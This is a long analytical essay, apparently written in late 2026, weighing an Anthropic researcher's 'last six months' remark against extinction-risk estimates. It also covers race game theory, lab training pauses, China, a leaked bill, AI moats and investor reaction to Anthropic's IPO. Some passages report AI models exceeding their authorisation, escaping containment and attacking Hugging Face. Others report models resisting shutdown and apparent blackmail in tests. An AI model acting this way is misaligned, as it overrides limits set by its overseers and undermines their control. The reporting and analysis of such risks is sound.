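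Anthropic had about forty people when Vendrov arrived, all on two floors of one building, and even then an employee at lunch who spoke for everybody was wrong about the person across the table. By October 2026 it was a far larger company, which Vendrov called a "massive organization with many silos and secrets". A researcher there sees his own team and his friends, who probably share his outlook more than a random colleague would. Presumably nobody else from Anthropic was at Shaughnessy's dinner to disagree with him. The lunch shows how easily a sincere employee can overstate what his colleagues think, but it isn't evidence of how many people there are worried today, since Vendrov himself insists that his memoir describes one junior employee's experience over a few months, not what Anthropic is like.

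Carlsmith's post helps separate the things they might agree about. Before joining Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, he spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he came to lead a team studying how much was at stake with advanced AI. Early on, someone summed up the hypotheses the team was investigating as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". "Soon" was about when powerful AI would arrive, "fast" about how quickly it would then improve, "big" about how much it would change the economy and the world, and "bad" about whether it would cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith's own reports were mostly about the last hypothesis, including whether AI systems might seek power or scheme against the people training them.

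A company that hires people with this background will naturally have many employees who take "AI bad" seriously. But one can accept any of the four hypotheses without the others, and the six-month remark, read literally, requires the most extreme version of all four. Public statements from staff give good reason to believe that worry about "bad" is widespread at Anthropic, but no reason to believe that a majority there holds such an extreme view about "soon" and "fast".

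### The remark beside Coxon's thread

Coxon put his name to his warning and resigned over it, and reporters could question him and his colleagues. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 10 September other researchers had backed the warning and the Pentagon had rejected it. The dinner guest was not named, gave no interview and, as far as anyone knows, kept his job. Nobody outside his circle can ask him to confirm, explain or retract the remark. The six-month remark is also vaguer than any of the signed warnings of September, which Axios had itself described as vague and "impossible to validate or appraise".

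The claims also differ in certainty and timing. Coxon said "could", and he was similarly tentative with reporters. "The word doom is kind of silly," he told Axios, before saying that serious leaders in the industry were on record as expecting "the potential for human extinction". He gave no probability in the thread. The dinner guest gave none either, but he talked as if the outcome were settled when he called these his last six months. His date was at most half a year away, while Coxon's was the end of the decade, which was more than three years away, or more than four if the decade runs to the end of 2030.

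Nothing shows that Coxon's thread prompted the six-month remark, other than that they came a month apart. If the dinner took place before 8 September, Coxon's posts cannot have influenced what the guest said. If it took place afterwards, the guest was speaking when people at Anthropic commonly talked about extinction, and he may have been expressing a mood that Coxon had helped to create. The thread could also have affected Shaughnessy, who might have thought the story worth telling only because AI researchers' private fears had been in the news for weeks. If the thread influenced either of them, the remark is not fully independent support for Coxon's claim that people at the labs are privately afraid.

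### The risk in a single half-year

The public figures make it possible to say roughly how far the remark goes beyond what other insiders have said. Ten years contain twenty half-years. Let P be the chance of extinction over the whole period and h the chance in any one half-year, given that people have survived until then. If h is always the same, the chance of surviving all twenty is (1 − h) multiplied by itself twenty times, and this must equal 1 − P. Therefore:

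h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/20)

Hubinger's figure of 10% makes P 0.1 and h about 0.5%, or one chance in 190. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that leading researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or "sometimes far higher".

| Risk over ten years | Risk in each half-year, if spread evenly |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 10.9% |
| 99.9999% | 50% |

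Dividing by twenty gives nearly the right answer for 10%, but for 50% it gives 2.5%, which is too low. The half-yearly risk is higher because the risk in each later half-year applies only if people have survived until then. Even a pessimist who thinks extinction within ten years is 90% likely would put the chance of surviving the next six months at about 89%, if the risk is the same in every half-year.

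Some well-known estimates can't go into this table. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* reports that Dario Amodei has spoken of a 25% chance that AI ends in disaster. He attached no date to it, and "disaster" is broader than extinction, so it can't be converted into a six-month figure. Stanciuc noted that some serious researchers put the risk at effectively zero because they don't think the field is heading for the sudden jump in capability that the argument depends on.

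The 0.5% figure might be too low, even as an account of what Hubinger himself believes. He wrote "more than" 10%, so 10% is a lower bound. The risk also may not be spread evenly over time. If the danger comes mainly from recursive self-improvement, someone who thinks that process is about to begin should put far more of the risk in the next six months. For example, a researcher might see a 20% chance that it starts within six months, and a 25% chance that, if it does, it kills everyone before the six months are over. Together these give a 5% risk, ten times the even figure. That researcher would have reason to be very frightened, but would still see a 95% chance of surviving the six months.

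Even if all of a 10% risk fell within the next six months, the chance of surviving them would be 90%. Hubinger's "more than" allows a higher number, but someone who expected to be dead by spring would hardly describe the danger as more than 10% within a decade. A 50% chance of extinction within six months is about 95 times the half-yearly risk that comes from spreading a 10% risk evenly over a decade. The dinner guest's words, taken literally, imply a chance above 50%. The closest statement an Anthropic employee had signed in September was Marks's, which used the words "could" and "in the next few years".

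## What Arrington and his host said about rivals, China and regulation

Some of Anthropic's own researchers fear that AI will kill everyone, which raises the question of why the company doesn't stop building it. According to RuntimeWire's report of the interview, Shaughnessy's answer was that stopping would do little good because other companies and China would carry on. Arrington called this a "catch-22". A company that worries enough to stop leaves the work to companies that worry less.

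### The case for carrying on

The argument is stronger than it first sounds, because a company that shuts down removes only its own models from the market. Its customers can switch to a rival within days, its researchers and investors can follow them, and it loses whatever influence it had over its competitors. Amodei (2026) gives an example of this influence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When people choose to work at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls the general effect a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best for the company in the lead.

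China adds a further difficulty, because a US law could bind every American lab but not one in Beijing. In a paper that imagined two versions of 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI, and that their main task was to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, many US policymakers and think tanks treat the contest as zero-sum and expect whoever first reaches something like AGI to gain a strategic advantage and win.

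A small model shows how much depends on that belief. Two companies, A and B, each choose once whether to stop or continue. If only one continues, it takes the whole market and gets 10, while the other gets 0. If both continue, they split the market and lose some of the gain by rushing, which leaves each with 3. If both stop, each keeps a decent business in existing products, worth 6. A's result comes first in each cell.

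| The winner gains | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| A continues | 10, 0 | 3, 3 |

Whatever B does, A gets more by continuing (10 instead of 6 if B stops, and 3 instead of 0 if B continues). B faces the same numbers, so both continue and get 3 each, although each would have got 6 if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the situation Shaughnessy described. A could escape it by promising to stop if B does too. If each company could check on the other, the choice would be between 6 and 3, and self-interest would be enough reason to choose 6.

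Now suppose that superintelligence kills everyone, whichever company builds it, and count that as −100 for both.

| Everyone dies whoever wins | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 6, 6 | −100, −100 |
| A continues | −100, −100 | −100, −100 |

If B stops, A should stop too, because continuing would be catastrophically worse. If B continues, A gets −100 whatever it does, so it still has no reason to continue. "They will do it anyway" is a good argument when there is a prize to win, but an Anthropic researcher who took the six-month remark literally could not use it to justify continuing the work.

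Most people at Anthropic presumably have something between these two tables in mind, in which catastrophe is possible and its likelihood depends on who builds the system and how. A rival's persistence can then be a reason to continue, but only if taking part lowers the total risk. Suppose that B on its own has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that A is more careful and has a 1% chance. If the two chances are independent, the risk with both companies at work is:

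1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.05) = 5.95%

A has made things slightly worse by adding its own risk to B's. To offset this, A's presence would have to cut B's risk by roughly a fifth, to about 4%. A might manage this by publishing safety research, pushing for good laws, or making B look bad to job candidates. But if A were no more careful than B and had a 5% risk of its own, it would have to cut B's risk to zero.

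A's presence might also increase B's risk by making B hurry. Amodei accepts this, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He runs Anthropic and believes that its record over six years vindicates its strategy overall, but nobody has measured either effect.

### OpenAI's pauses

Shaughnessy assumed Anthropic's competitors would go on without it. By the time the interview came out, OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training twice in two months.

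OpenAI announced the first slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It cited its models' attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety rules. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI was also moving resources to safety. According to Axios, the pause was to last two weeks and applied to some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks for a score.

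The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI had also disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by visiting government websites without authorisation. On 28 September the company held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that it had become more persistent in finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

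These pauses were useful even though no rival joined in, because OpenAI's own models had been escaping containment and the company could fix that on its own. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by 18 November the company's frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The pauses didn't ruin OpenAI's competitive position either. In mid-November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was about as capable as Anthropic's best model.

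OpenAI may have given up less than it seemed to by postponing some training, because it was short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted on 11 September that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its computers. Two pauses of about a fortnight each are also weak evidence of what would happen to a lab that stopped for a year.

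On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, a step that Shaughnessy's argument had made sound pointless. He said there had been no incident, and that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make it up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China.

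Better security is worth having whatever competitors do. If someone steals a lab's model weights, the lab loses its lead, and the thief gets a powerful model and may remove its safeguards.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so he and Shaughnessy agree about a permanent halt. But Anthropic's delay shows that a company can slow down for a reason it considers good while its rivals keep going.

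### Slowing down together

The labs have also discussed slowing down together, which would get them out of the situation in the first table. Shortly before Siddiqui wrote in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs.

The day after that report, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access, as some bank supervisors do. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The evaluators matter most for the race, because rivals have little reason to rely on a company's promise to slow down if they can't see whether it is keeping it.

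Amodei admitted that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is the likely obstacle, since regulators usually treat rivals who agree to hold back their products as a cartel.

He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have done much with the time. He compared testing that year's models for dangerous behaviour to studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models do deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study how these faults arise and try to fix them. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

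In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more technical proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that he wanted the whole industry to accept limits, with perplexity as a shared measure. As Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) explained, perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. To calculate it, researchers take N fragments of real text and note the probability p that the model gave to each fragment before seeing it:

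perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that always gives the correct fragment a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, the same as if it were guessing at random among eight options. If the probability rises to one in four, the perplexity falls to 4. Better models have lower perplexity, so an agreement could limit how low perplexity may go or how fast it may fall.

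The measure is attractive because it is a single number that a company can compute during pretraining, long before anyone uses the model. But it only measures how well the model predicts text. A company could stay within the limit and still make its model much more dangerous in later training, when the model learns to pursue long tasks by itself. Companies would also have to test their models on the same text, because some text is easier to predict.

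Altman went through three pacing proposals with his staff, but The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would discover how hard it is to pace the technology at all, let alone get every frontier developer to agree on a method. On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. It called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also praised commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

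Amodei's essay of the same day was more concrete. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. This wait would slow recursive self-improvement only slightly, but other labs could easily copy it. By early December, neither company had announced an agreement binding both.

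Trust may be harder to arrange than measurement. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and resigned about three months before publishing an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), on 26 November. Zarkesh accepts that Anthropic's founders and staff sincerely want to do good, but argues that this is part of the problem. Like Coxon, Zarkesh thinks that trusting one's own company more than its rivals feeds the race, and adds that such trust can also justify weakening a safety rule that might make the company lose its lead.

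According to the letter, Anthropic at first doubted whether it should do any research that made models more capable, then decided to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward. Later, in Zarkesh's account, people there came to think that advancing towards recursive self-improvement was desirable, and the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if certain conditions were met.

Zarkesh's best point is that the more charitably Anthropic judges OpenAI, the harder it becomes for Anthropic to justify its own speed on safety grounds. Anthropic therefore has an incentive to think badly of OpenAI, which makes an agreement less likely. On this view, Arrington's catch-22 is partly self-inflicted, because a lab that is sure its rivals won't stop has little reason to find out whether they would.

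Zarkesh cites OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity figures as evidence that rivals might deserve more trust. Frontier labs usually guard these figures closely, and OpenAI had no assurance that others would publish theirs. The letter also concedes that OpenAI may favour a perplexity limit because it expects to do well under one.

Zarkesh can speak with authority about how people at Anthropic reasoned. The claim that Anthropic has sped up the race overall is more speculative, because it depends on guessing what OpenAI, Google and the Chinese labs would have done without Anthropic. Zarkesh had also left before the pretraining delay, and credits the company for the delay.

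### China

China's labs took no part in any of this. Anthropic and OpenAI could safely slow down together only for as long as their lead lasted. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, makes this his main objection to Amodei's plan. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and the United States is nowhere near that far ahead.

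But Lifland reaches the opposite conclusion to Shaughnessy's. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then make a determined attempt to negotiate a joint slowdown. He thinks American labs should resume only if the talks failed and China seemed set on racing regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

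The two governments had already begun to talk when Shaughnessy spoke. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in a footnote to his essay. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this.

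None of these understandings limits how capable a model either country may build. They could still help with the first steps towards such a limit, since a hotline lets each side ask about an accident before assuming the worst. For now, Shaughnessy's expectation that Chinese labs would carry on still fairly describes their behaviour.

How fast Chinese AI developers progress depends partly on American policy, because the most advanced chips come from companies that the US government can regulate. TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of interviews, reports that Amodei compared selling such chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and pointed out that Chinese AI leaders blamed chip restrictions for holding them back.

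Until this autumn, Chinese labs could avoid the restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The Business Times (2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cited unnamed sources who said the Chinese lab Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

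If the rule works as intended, American labs will have more time to slow down, but they may instead keep going and enjoy a bigger lead. The rule could also make an agreement harder to reach, since Chinese officials might reasonably doubt that a country trying to cut off their computing power wants to slow down together. Amodei wants both tight export controls and cooperation on safety. That combination isn't hopeless, since the Soviet Union and the United States negotiated arms limits while competing in almost everything else, but China would have to accept limits on AI from the country restricting its access to chips.

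Shaughnessy's argument is therefore strong against Anthropic closing down or stopping for years while everyone else continues, but it is much weaker against a delay of a few weeks to fix a known problem, or a promise to stop if others do.

### Regulatory capture and the leaked bill

Arrington also objected to letting the leading labs set the pace of regulation, which he called regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of it in 1971. Capture can happen without bribery, because a rule for an industry matters a lot to a few companies and only slightly to each member of the public, so the companies send lawyers and lobbyists and the public doesn't get involved. The companies also know more about the technology than officials do, so a busy legislator may be glad to get a finished draft from them.

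Established companies can benefit from strict rules because the cost of compliance often doesn't grow with the size of the business. Suppose a safety audit costs $10 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual sales, but half for a start-up with $20 million.

Investors in start-ups often make this argument. According to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), a summary of an August episode of the *All-In* podcast, the investor David Sacks said that proposed AI rules would help established firms, stifle innovation and perhaps cede the lead to China. Matt Perault, who works on AI policy for the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, told Lawfare that in its "Little Tech" agenda his firm asked for no handouts, only a level playing field on which small companies could compete aggressively. Both men, like Arrington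 and Amodei, have investments or employers with a stake in the question.

In its simplest form, the charge doesn't fit what Anthropic had publicly requested. Amodei published a policy essay in June. *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), an online summary of the essay, compares its proposal to aviation regulation. Models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to pass outside tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block an unsafe one. A start-up that builds an app on somebody else's model would never reach the threshold. The tests would apply to Anthropic, its large rivals and any newcomer rich enough to train a frontier model.

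On 16 October, a week after the interview came out, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026). They objected that evaluators would need no licence, that the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

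The provision on blocking matters most. Under the leaked bill, a lab could release a model unless the government proved that it was dangerous, whereas an aircraft manufacturer must show that a new design is safe before it can carry passengers. Officials would often need evidence from inside the lab to prove danger. The word "imminent" would make that proof even harder, because recursive self-improvement involves a chain of models, and a court might find no imminent danger in any one of them.

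Every frontier lab, including Anthropic, would have gained from that provision. So would any other company that sells across the country, including many start-ups, because it would have had fewer state laws to follow. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, so it would have been easy to start an evaluation business, but also easier for a lab to find a lenient evaluator if it could choose its own. State legislators and the people their laws protect would have lost out. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the bill, a variation on the Frontier Act, stronger than that act in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law.

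The bill is thus a poor example of strict rules that crush small competitors. Its critics complained that it required too little of the large ones. This supports a version of Arrington's charge that start-up investors mention less often, which is that the companies write rules that are easy for themselves. A stricter law could therefore be the way to prevent regulatory capture, though neither Sacks nor the companies in Delphi's portfolio would welcome one.

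Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for the draft, since a company that wants some law to pass may offer legislators the version they are most likely to accept. Amodei wrote in June that the company had earlier supported modest measures, such as transparency laws and export controls, because they "felt like all that was possible", even though they were not enough. On 30 November he publicly proposed much more, including mandatory testing and audits, evaluators inside every lab, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It is hard to tell from outside whether the draft or the essay better represents what Anthropic wants, but Congress would be voting on a bill, so the draft deserves at least as much attention.

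Even a strict and sincere proposal can favour the company that makes it. A speed limit that lets every lab improve at the same rate would preserve the current ranking, since labs that are behind could never catch up. A ceiling on how capable any model may be would let them catch up, because the leader would have to stop there first. Anthropic was at or near the top when Amodei proposed his speed limits. He might well have proposed them even if it had been behind, but legislators should also ask a lower-ranked lab for its view.

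Amodei cites bank supervisors as a model for his evaluators, but supervisors who spend years inside a bank can come to see its problems as the staff do. An evaluator who depends on a lab for access, and might want a job there later, is under similar pressure. Fixed terms, publicly funded salaries and a duty to report to someone outside the lab would all help.

The main reply to Arrington is that a rule can benefit established firms and still reduce risk. Clinical trials are so expensive that they favour large drug companies, but they also keep dangerous medicines off the market, and few people would abolish them to help small competitors. If Anthropic would profit from a rule, that is a good reason to examine it closely, but it doesn't show that the rule would fail. A critic still has to argue that the rule wouldn't make models safer, or that another rule would do so with less harm to competition.

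Arrington's objection is more persuasive as a point about who decides. The labs have to supply much of the information, because nobody else has access to their newest models. But a government can take evidence from a company without letting it choose the standard, the evaluator and the date. Coxon had made a similar complaint in September, when he objected to private companies making such decisions for everyone. He and Arrington largely agree on this point, although Coxon is worried about extinction and Arrington about regulatory capture.

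### Moats

Arrington told Shaughnessy that moats are hard to build in AI, and the rankings support him. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the index with 154 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was two points behind, well within the margin of error. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later reached 169. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174, and by 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

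First place therefore changed hands at least twice in 2026, among three companies. Leads were just as short in 2025. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, Google took first place on 31 March 2025 and lost it to OpenAI 16 days later. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's five-point lead in November, equal to about four months of progress at that rate, lasted about a week.

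Chinese labs are a little further back. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which corresponds to 7 to 14 points. He wants tighter chip controls, and a narrow lead strengthens the case for them, although a wide one would make his company look better to investors. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so anyone with enough computers can run something close to what the leading American labs were selling at most a year ago.

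Even so, customers don't always buy the cheapest model that is nearly as good as the best. According to TBPN Digest, Amodei claimed in January that Anthropic had almost never lost a business contract to a Chinese model. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. A bank that has connected a model to its systems, approved its security and trained its staff to use it won't switch just because another model scores three points higher. It may also be reluctant to send confidential documents to a Chinese company, though it could avoid sending them by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

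Computing power is the other possible moat. Anthropic calls it the most important ingredient for developing frontier models and says democracies have a substantial lead in it. Very few companies can afford enough of it, and the November chip rule makes it scarcer for Chinese ones. Arrington's view is therefore more accurate for models than for companies. Each model soon loses its advantage, but the same few firms keep producing the next one.

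Quick turnover mostly helps start-ups that build on these models. They can bargain with competing suppliers, switch when a better model appears, or download an open-weight one and stop paying for access. But their competitors can do the same. A product made of a few clever instructions to somebody else's model is easy to copy, and the lab that makes the model may copy it first. A company selling one needs something the model can't provide, such as private data, loyal customers or permission to operate in a regulated industry.

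Because leads are short, labs have to spend heavily on each new model to keep customers who could leave for the next one, which adds to the pressure to race. But a lab that falls behind for a while can recover. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September and was level with Anthropic by the middle of November. If leads come and go this easily, a lab can pause for several weeks with less risk than Shaughnessy's argument implies.

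That would change if recursive self-improvement began in earnest, because a lab three months ahead could use its better model to extend its lead, and its rivals might never catch up. People who expect this have the strongest motive to race and also the most reason to fear the result.

Open-weight models make every plan for slowing down harder. If a closed American model acquires a dangerous ability, its developer can add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model. If Chinese labs are 6 to 12 months behind and keep publishing their weights, anyone may be able to download a model with the same ability within a year, and no one can withdraw it after thousands of people have copied the weights.

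## How investors received the warnings, September to November 2026

Arrington and Shaughnessy are both professional investors, but RuntimeWire's report contains little about how the six-month remark affected them. After Arrington asked whether it was a joke, the reported discussion was about competition, regulation and moats. Neither man appears to have announced a change to his investments.

Start-ups usually take years to repay their investors, so anyone who expected the world to end by spring would have no reason to back another one. A venture investor who keeps funding them probably doesn't believe the remark literally, but may still think the researcher was sincere, or that there is a smaller danger over a longer period.

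No other investor appears to have responded publicly to the remark, which is unsurprising because only one outlet covered it. Coxon's thread and Hubinger's reply had reached far more investors a month earlier, while Anthropic was preparing to sell them shares.

### Wall Street in September

In the week of Coxon's thread, The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that Hubinger's warning had caused a stir in Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington, and could complicate Anthropic's IPO. His reply was arguably more awkward for the company than the thread, because investors could dismiss Coxon as someone who had left after a few months, but Hubinger still led alignment science there.

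Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded that week, so there is no share price by which to measure the effect of the warnings. Investors who wanted to bet against either company had to sell shares in a listed business partner, such as the chipmaker Nvidia, and those shares move for many other reasons. No published study appears to have isolated the effect of the warnings.

David Sacks was the best-known investor to respond. After Coxon's resignation, he said the IPO "must be paused" until somebody had investigated the claims, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Sacks had long accused Anthropic of exploiting safety fears for political advantage, and he wants the United States to develop AI quickly, so his demand is poor evidence that he feared extinction. An investigation would have embarrassed Anthropic whether it found the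 staff were right or exaggerating.

AI shares fell heavily in the autumn. A chart in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) shows that Nvidia fell 47.5% and the Nasdaq Composite 17.9% between 6 October and 20 November. The Delphi Podcast released the Arrington interview on 9 October, but the timing alone doesn't show that investors sold because of the insiders' fears.

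Investors were reportedly afraid that AI would earn too little to repay the money borrowed to build it, rather than that it would become too powerful to control. Scherer (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO is a matter of Wall Street vs Main Street*, traces the trouble to late September, when Oracle signalled that it could not open a flagship data centre on time. News followed that OpenAI's revenue was lower than earlier reports had suggested and that Anthropic's growth had slowed. In October the Australian company Firmus, which rents out AI chips, abandoned a stock market debut that would have valued it at more than 500 times its annual revenue. Investors then began to doubt similar companies, including CoreWeave.

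### What Anthropic told buyers

Anthropic published its prospectus in October, with roughly 90 pages of risk factors. It disclosed that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers built or ran it without appropriate safeguards. That statement included no probability or date. Anthropic also disclosed that during tests its models had tried to avoid being shut down and had done things that looked like blackmail. It added that people trying to make chemical or biological weapons could get real help from its strongest models.

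US securities law explains why a company would print this in a document meant to sell its shares. A company going public must describe the material factors that make its shares a risky investment. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a false statement or a misleading omission in the registration papers without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable.

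Lawyers respond by listing almost anything a disappointed shareholder might later complain about, so a danger's inclusion in a prospectus is weak evidence that the company considers it likely. But Anthropic would have found this danger hard to leave out after Hubinger's public estimate in September. The test results also belong in the prospectus, because US courts have let shareholders sue companies that described a danger as hypothetical when it had already happened.

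The disclosure matters legally for disasters after which shareholders could still sue, such as a model that escapes, damages other companies' computers and leaves Anthropic with large fines. It would not help anyone in the event of human extinction.

Senator Elizabeth Warren thought disclosure was not enough. After the filing, she wrote to Amodei that the risks called for more scrutiny before they became tied to the public markets. Her objections covered both what AI might do and what a failed IPO might do to people's pensions. Most other critics concentrated on one or the other.

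### Objections about losses and spending commitments

On 10 November, Gary Marcus, whose rebuttal of the extinction claim had circulated in September, gave his reasons for not buying Anthropic shares in *Just say no to Anthropic's IPO* (Marcus, 2026). He pointed out that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion although it had never made a profit, except possibly in one unusual and heavily subsidised quarter. It also had nearly $900 billion in future liabilities, and its quarterly revenue growth had slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third.

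Marcus blamed the slowdown partly on the end of "tokenmaxxing", customers' fashion for using as much AI as they could, and partly on good Chinese competitors. The second explanation resembles Arrington's view that moats are hard to build in AI. Anthropic had been fairly open about its prospects, writing in a passage of its prospectus that Marcus reproduced, "We expect our costs will increase over time and our losses will continue."

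The $900 billion consists of leases and purchases, mostly of computing, that Anthropic has promised to pay for in future years. Scherer calls it a form of off-balance-sheet debt and puts it at more than 25 times annual revenue, but the multiple depends on which revenue figure is used. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports revenue of $16.2 billion for the first half of 2026. With the growth rates above, this implies about $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year if sales stayed at that level. The commitments were about 13 times that annual figure. Even so, Anthropic could meet them only if it kept growing quickly or raised much more money.

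Stan also reports a loss of $104 billion over the first nine months of the year. Much of that was a one-off charge, so the total greatly overstates what the business lost in daily operations. The spending commitments are a more serious worry for shareholders because Anthropic must pay for the computers even if customers don't want them.

Scherer was mainly concerned about who would bear the losses. Before the IPO, venture funds, large technology companies and Anthropic's staff carried most of the risk. A public listing would pass some of it to ordinary savers, many of whom would own the shares through a pension fund without having chosen them. He agreed that a successful sale might restore confidence in AI shares for a time, but thought it would not fix the underlying weakness.

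Also on 10 November, SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, published a letter urging caution over the IPO. It had earlier asked Morgan Stanley, one of the two lead banks, to postpone the sale. The bank had little reason to agree, since it would earn its fee by completing the sale.

Someone could accept all these financial objections and still think that AI poses no danger to human life, which is close to Marcus's position. He doubted that Anthropic would be valuable enough to justify its price, whereas anyone who takes the six-month remark literally has to believe that the company's technology is about to become immensely powerful.

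### Objections about safety

The MisAnthropic Statement appeared on 18 November, the day before the shares began trading. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised it. The Center was now campaigning against Amodei's company, although he had signed its short 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

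The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe. Three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also signed. The list also included Max Tegmark, who campaigns to stop the race to superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

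The Center made three charges:

- Anthropic warns that recursive self-improvement could escape human control, yet presents it to investors as one of its main advantages.
- In February it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, by dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally.
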